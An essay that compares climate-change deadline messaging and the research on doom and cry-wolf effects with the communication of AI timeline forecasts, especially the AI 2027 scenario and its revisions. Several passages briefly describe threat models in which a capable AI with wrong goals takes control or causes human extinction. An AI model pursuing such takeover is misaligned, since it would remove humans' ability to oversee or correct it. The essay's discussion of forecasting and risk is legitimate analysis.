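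Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, used data from 60 of the countries to compare the political left and right. Three messages raised both belief in climate change and support for climate policy across the spectrum. One described successful protests and other collective efforts, and the other two asked people to write a letter, either to a child who would read it in 25 years or from their future self. The doom message was not among the three, so a campaigner who wants to win over conservatives probably has better options than alarm. In the control group, conservatives believed less in climate change than liberals (74 against 81 out of 100), but they did just as much in a task that paid for planting trees.

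That task is the part of the megastudy that bears on fatalism. Participants could check up to eight pages of numbers for certain digits, and each page they finished paid for a real tree. People who had read the doom message finished fewer pages than the control group. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid descriptions of the damage may have made planting a few trees seem futile. But the messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, so people may have run out of patience with the survey. Some of the negative effects remained after an adjustment for time, so time is probably not the only cause.

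A follow-up used a task in which skipping the work saved no time. In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 3,055 people in six countries who had just taken part in the megastudy. In each round, people could either rest for ten seconds and earn a small donation or click on boxes for ten seconds and earn a larger one. The donations went to a climate charity in half of the rounds and to a charity that provides food in the other half.

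This time the doom message helped. Its readers chose to work for the climate about 3% more often than the control group did, relative to how often they worked for the food charity. If the message had made them feel helpless, they should have worked less. But the result is fragile. Cutler and colleagues tested eleven messages, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, and the doom message's p-value was 0.036. They also fitted a model to the choices to separate motivation from random inconsistency, and the doom message wasn't among the four that consistently raised motivation in that analysis. Together, the two tasks give little reason to expect either paralysis or a surge of effort.

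### When the date passes

The cry-wolf effect requires warnings that have already failed, and many climate warnings have. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 contained no mention of uncertainty. The forecasts from before 2000 put the apocalypse 22 years away on average, and the later ones put it 21 years away. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports a similar pattern in American news coverage from 2000 to 2021, in which demands to act "now" rose sharply but explicit time horizons hardly changed.

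In Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), Fischbeck compared the record to the boy who cried wolf and said that after many failures "I may be unwilling to take future forecasts seriously." That is a reasonable guess about how people react, but the 48 expired forecasts are not evidence for it, because they only show how often forecasters were wrong. Measuring lost trust would require finding out whether people had heard the forecasts, remembered them when the date came, and believed climate scientists less afterwards.

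The count isn't a fair measure of the forecasters either. Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can only observe apocalyptic forecasts that fail, since nobody would be left to observe a correct one. Point-of-no-return dates are also hard to check. If someone warns that collapse will become unavoidable after 2015, then 2016 looks much the same whether the warning was right or wrong. Listeners may well count it as a false alarm anyway, but again someone would have to measure whether they do.

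In an experiment on weather warnings, psychologists at the University of Washington found that false alarms made people less likely to follow later warnings. PreventionWeb describes this as the first evidence for the cry-wolf effect in this setting. The psychologists also found that people trusted the warnings more, and were more likely to follow them, when the warnings gave a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

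Outside the laboratory, the effect is harder to find. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, called the existing research on tornado warnings "incomplete and inconclusive". Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, studied the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual rate of false alarms predicted neither whether people took shelter nor how many false alarms they thought there were. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow the warnings closely notice more of the mistakes and also take more precautions.

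It's unclear how much of this carries over to climate deadlines. A tornado warning comes from a familiar agency, means an hour in the basement, and proves right or wrong the same day. Climate deadlines come from many different people, run for years, and usually pass without a visible event. Slow feedback should weaken the cry-wolf effect because most people will have forgotten the date, but opponents of climate policy have good reason to remind them.

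The finding about probabilities seems more useful. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, a paper about volcanoes, reviews warning research and concludes that compliance suffers most when people take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. "Twelve years left" was a yes-or-no prediction, unlike the IPCC's "likely between 2030 and 2052". Unfortunately, blunt forecasts spread further. Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts which admitted uncertainty had fewer search results, and that 81% of scientists' forecasts admitted it, compared with less than half of other people's. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created in 1947 to warn of nuclear war, is blunt but can't miss a date, because its hands, as Asayama notes, have no literal meaning.

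The twelve-year deadline runs out only in 2030, but the 1.5°C limit allows an earlier test, because 2024 was the first calendar year to average more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. (The Paris limit refers to long-term warming, so one such year doesn't break it.) The warming is arriving earlier than the IPCC's best estimate, so the warning wasn't a false alarm. But people who expected sudden catastrophe at 1.5°C have now lived through a year above it. If Hulme is right about expired countdowns, some of them should now be fatalistic and others cynical.

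Those reactions would look different in a survey. Someone who thinks it is too late may still trust climate scientists completely and have lost only the belief that action would help (response efficacy), whereas someone who feels misled would trust the scientists less. Asking people how worried they are wouldn't distinguish the two. National averages from before and after 2024 would also be hard to interpret, because elections and energy prices affect what people think about climate policy too. Comparing people who had heard of the 1.5°C limit before 2024 with people who hadn't would be more informative.

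## Do countdowns to advanced AI carry the same dangers?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated ability, and a good one spreads probability over many years. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030, and 47% to later or never. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. AI forecasts often have this lopsided shape because a breakthrough can come only a few years earlier than expected but could come decades later. The forecaster can honestly name either year, but listeners will get quite different messages from them.

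The event a countdown predicts also matters. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates the date when AI gains some ability from the dates of a point of no return, a visible takeover and human extinction. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly predicts when AI will gain certain abilities. One milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI. Another is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

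### A scenario with a year in its title

In April 2025 the group published its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the near future. In the summary given in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 AI takes over coding, speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent within the year. The story then splits into two endings, a "race" that leads to human extinction and a "slowdown" that humanity survives.

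"AI 2027" was a threshold forecast. It described itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation", stated that its goal was accuracy, and never claimed that action would be useless after 2027. But the year in its title was the mode, the single most likely year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2028 for AGI, and his co-author Eli Lifland had 2031.

The early year in *AI 2027* appears to have been a sincere forecast, though slightly out of date by publication, and not an attempt to frighten people, as some readers suspected. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. That median was 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and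 it moved to 2028 two months before publication. Other people who shared the fears behind the scenario still thought the title was a mistake, because it drew attention in 2025 but would damage credibility that they would need in 2027.

The press presented the forecast as a deadline, as it had with "twelve years". When the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates at the end of 2025, Inc ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The group complained that such articles treated 2027 as a confident prediction, and that several made the revision look bigger than it was by comparing the old mode with a new median. It also conceded that it hadn't displayed the old medians prominently.

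Even eWeek's fairly careful *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) got this wrong. It described the authors as "backpedaling", then explained that 2027 had only ever been "a central estimate", although both medians were later than 2027.

### Which way did the dates move?

Climate deadlines have mostly moved later. The AI Futures Project's dates have gone both ways.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
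|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Mid-2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

The April 2026 revision came after coding agents improved faster than the forecasters had expected, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again that August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

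METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

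Someone who had dismissed the AI 2027 scenario in January 2026, when Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030, would have been badly misled. A late forecast can still describe very fast change. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August they estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. The 1.7-fold acceleration in November put AI's contribution to research about five months ahead of the scenario.

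Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but were still too cautious, as was Todd. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though just slightly. Something they said would take six months usually took six to eighteen.

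There are good reasons to doubt the 2027 date. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured the automation of AI research, which is weak evidence about whether automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. AI systems may need data from other fields that is slow to collect. Extra computing power for experiments may also explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. And some estimates of AI's contribution rest on staff reports that seem far too high. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about trade-offs like this, and their answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

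According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a long-standing sceptic of short timelines, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than human experts before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Despite this disagreement, neither thinks the event is certain or that its chance is negligible.

### What would a quiet 2027 show?

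Suppose one forecaster gave a 30% chance that an AI milestone would arrive by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gave 5%. If the milestone doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours the sceptic by about 1.4 to 1, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 95% chance and the forecaster gave it 70%. Someone who began by trusting the two equally should then lower the probability that the forecaster has the better model from 50% to 42%.

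Now suppose a reader had heard "95% by 2027", a claim made up by someone other than the forecaster. For that reader the comparison is 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, and trust in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 5%.

| Chance of arrival by the end of 2027 | Probability it gave to nothing arriving | Trust after a quiet 2027 (from 50%, against a 5% sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 42% |
| 65% | 0.35 | 27% |
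| 95%, as misheard | 0.05 | 5% |

The middle row uses the top of the AI Futures Project's November range for AGI. The project has much more credibility at stake on 2027 now than it did with the scenario, and some loss of trust would be fair if AGI doesn't arrive that year. If it does arrive, that would be six-to-one evidence in favour of the 30% forecaster.

Early warnings also have to come before the event, so a run of apparent failures is normal. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says so every January is right every time but will see nine quiet years on average before the disaster. Repeated misses should still reduce trust. If a forecaster gives three separate events a 30% chance, a sceptic gives each 5%, and none happens, a listener's trust in the forecaster over the sceptic would fall from 50% to 29%. But listeners need to know the probability given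 with a warning before deciding that it failed.

The group's recent forecasts are harder to score because they assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, the predicted events would come later, just as cutting emissions postpones the end of a carbon budget, and an uneventful 2027 wouldn't count against the forecasts. This condition is reasonable, but it also gives the forecasters an excuse. Valentine (2025) warned early on, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, that if the scenario fails, its supporters could say that publishing it changed the outcome and conclude that they should keep frightening people. The remedy is to say in advance what would count as a slowdown.

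### Exhaustion and false alarms

Valentine wrote *Consider chilling out in 2028* for people on LessWrong, the forum where much of the worry about AI took shape. The post proposed that if 2028 felt "basically like" mid-2025, the community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom. Valentine was mainly concerned for the people giving the warnings, and argued that they had spent about two decades trying to frighten others into action. In the post's analogy, alarm makes sense in a burning house, but in a house sinking into quicksand over decades, it wears everyone out and leaves them just as trapped. Valentine had heard people ask whether it was ethical to have children and say there was no point in saving for retirement.

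This danger differs from the one Hulme described because the despair comes before the date. Valentine speculated that childhood trauma might be one cause and admitted that this could be wrong, but the exhaustion doesn't depend on that theory being right.

The first commenter under the post objected to the choice of year, arguing that most people with fairly short timelines expected the event in about 2032 to 2037, so its absence in 2028 would be consistent with roughly 80% of registered predictions. This is a good answer for anyone who has read those predictions, but most of the public has probably heard of only one scenario, which has 2027 in its title.

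Outside the community, critics of the AI industry already accuse it of crying wolf. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) says that people in technology have been calling unimaginable risks imminent for years and that none of it "has come to pass". The article's examples of failed predictions are Bill Gates's on the end of spam, Mark Zuckerberg's on the metaverse and Elon Musk's on Mars, none of which is a warning about AI. The AI warning it discusses most specifically, from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, gave a 10% chance of human extinction within about ten years. It is too early in 2026 to judge that forecast. Proposals to regulate AI don't count as failed forecasts either, since someone can want a safeguard against an event they think unlikely.

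The charge might do damage even if it's unfair. Marcus (2026) wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* in response to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had said on television that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm and that the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.

Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, gives another reason why outsiders dismiss warnings about AI: the way they are delivered. Hubinger mentioned extinction as if it were a fun fact. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, put the chance of AI badly disrupting ordinary life within a year at "maybe 20%", but surrounded the estimate with dry qualifications. Rode and Fischbeck found the same problem with climate forecasts, where those that admitted uncertainty tended to get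 less attention. A forecaster who gives a full range of probabilities may keep the trust of a small audience without ever reaching the wider public.

The press coverage in November gave the early end of the forecast, but it at least presented this as a possibility. The headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the defence news site Defense One, says that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

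### Does the climate argument carry over?

The danger of fatalism applies only partly to AI timelines. eWeek mentions critics who fear that dramatic timelines encourage fatalism, and Valentine's examples suggest that some people already feel it. But Hulme was writing about people who believe that a point of no return has passed. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, nobody will have reason to believe that, because the dangerous system won't exist yet. People are more likely to feel relief or to ridicule the warning. This is an inference from how the two kinds of warning work, and the climate experiments can't settle it.

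The larger difference is that climate damage grows gradually, so scientists can truthfully say that every tenth of a degree matters and it is never too late to act. Some people argue that a sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong goals could take control, after which human decisions would no longer change the outcome. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that this event, which he called "the point of no return", would come by 2030. Mowshowitz expects any such loss of control to be gradual, and calls it a realistic but unlikely possibility for 2027.

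If that argument is right, AI has a point of no return, though nobody knows its date, and Asayama and colleagues' complaint that "too late" is a fiction is much weaker. If it's wrong, AI is much more like climate change, with harms that accumulate and can be reduced at any time. The dispute over AI deadlines is therefore partly about AI itself, and studying how people respond to messages won't resolve it.

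Asayama and colleagues' fear that an emergency would justify whatever people already wanted seems to carry over best to AI. A short AI timeline can support two opposite policies. Lifland and colleagues conclude from theirs that companies should pause or slow frontier development, ideally under an international agreement. They also warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher. A government that hears only that the decisive technology is a year away, and that a rival wants it, may decide to build faster. eWeek also reports a worry that timelines could encourage reckless acceleration in the name of winning. Climate deadlines have no close equivalent, because no country gains a decisive advantage by reaching 1.5°C of warming first.

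The comparison with borrowing time is weaker, and again an inference. A country that overshoots its carbon budget leaves someone else to remove the CO2 later. Slowing AI development also moves the date, but it doesn't create such a debt, and many of the people giving the warnings want it. A closer match would be a company that releases a risky system now and promises to make it safe before releasing the next one.

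Tunnelling is easier to recognise. Someone who expects the decisive events in 2027 has little reason to start a research programme that will pay off in 2032. Jones and Marcus think that talk of extinction already draws attention away from present harms. Mowshowitz gives a useful test for the narrower problem of planning around one date. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about dates, but in Patel's discussion they agreed that the world needs a workable plan either way, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty.

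Some campaigners for a pause avoid dates altogether. They think the risk is already too high, so their demand is the same whether superintelligence is two years away or ten, and no missed forecast can discredit it. But legislators will still want to know why the matter can't wait until the next session.

AI also lacks a body with the IPCC's standing. Campaigners and journalists who said "twelve years" were simplifying an official report, and when they got it wrong, Allen and Skea could point to what the report said. In AI, the people who make the best-known forecast also campaign on it and correct the newspapers themselves. If the forecast fails, there is no separate institution to take the blame, and the case for caution may lose credibility along with them. So far, the revisions don't seem to have stopped policymakers from listening to them. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee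 on 30 September 2026, months after the "backpedaling" stories, according to the AI Futures Project. But this doesn't show what would happen if the forecast failed, because 2027 hadn't begun and the group's dates were by then moving earlier again.
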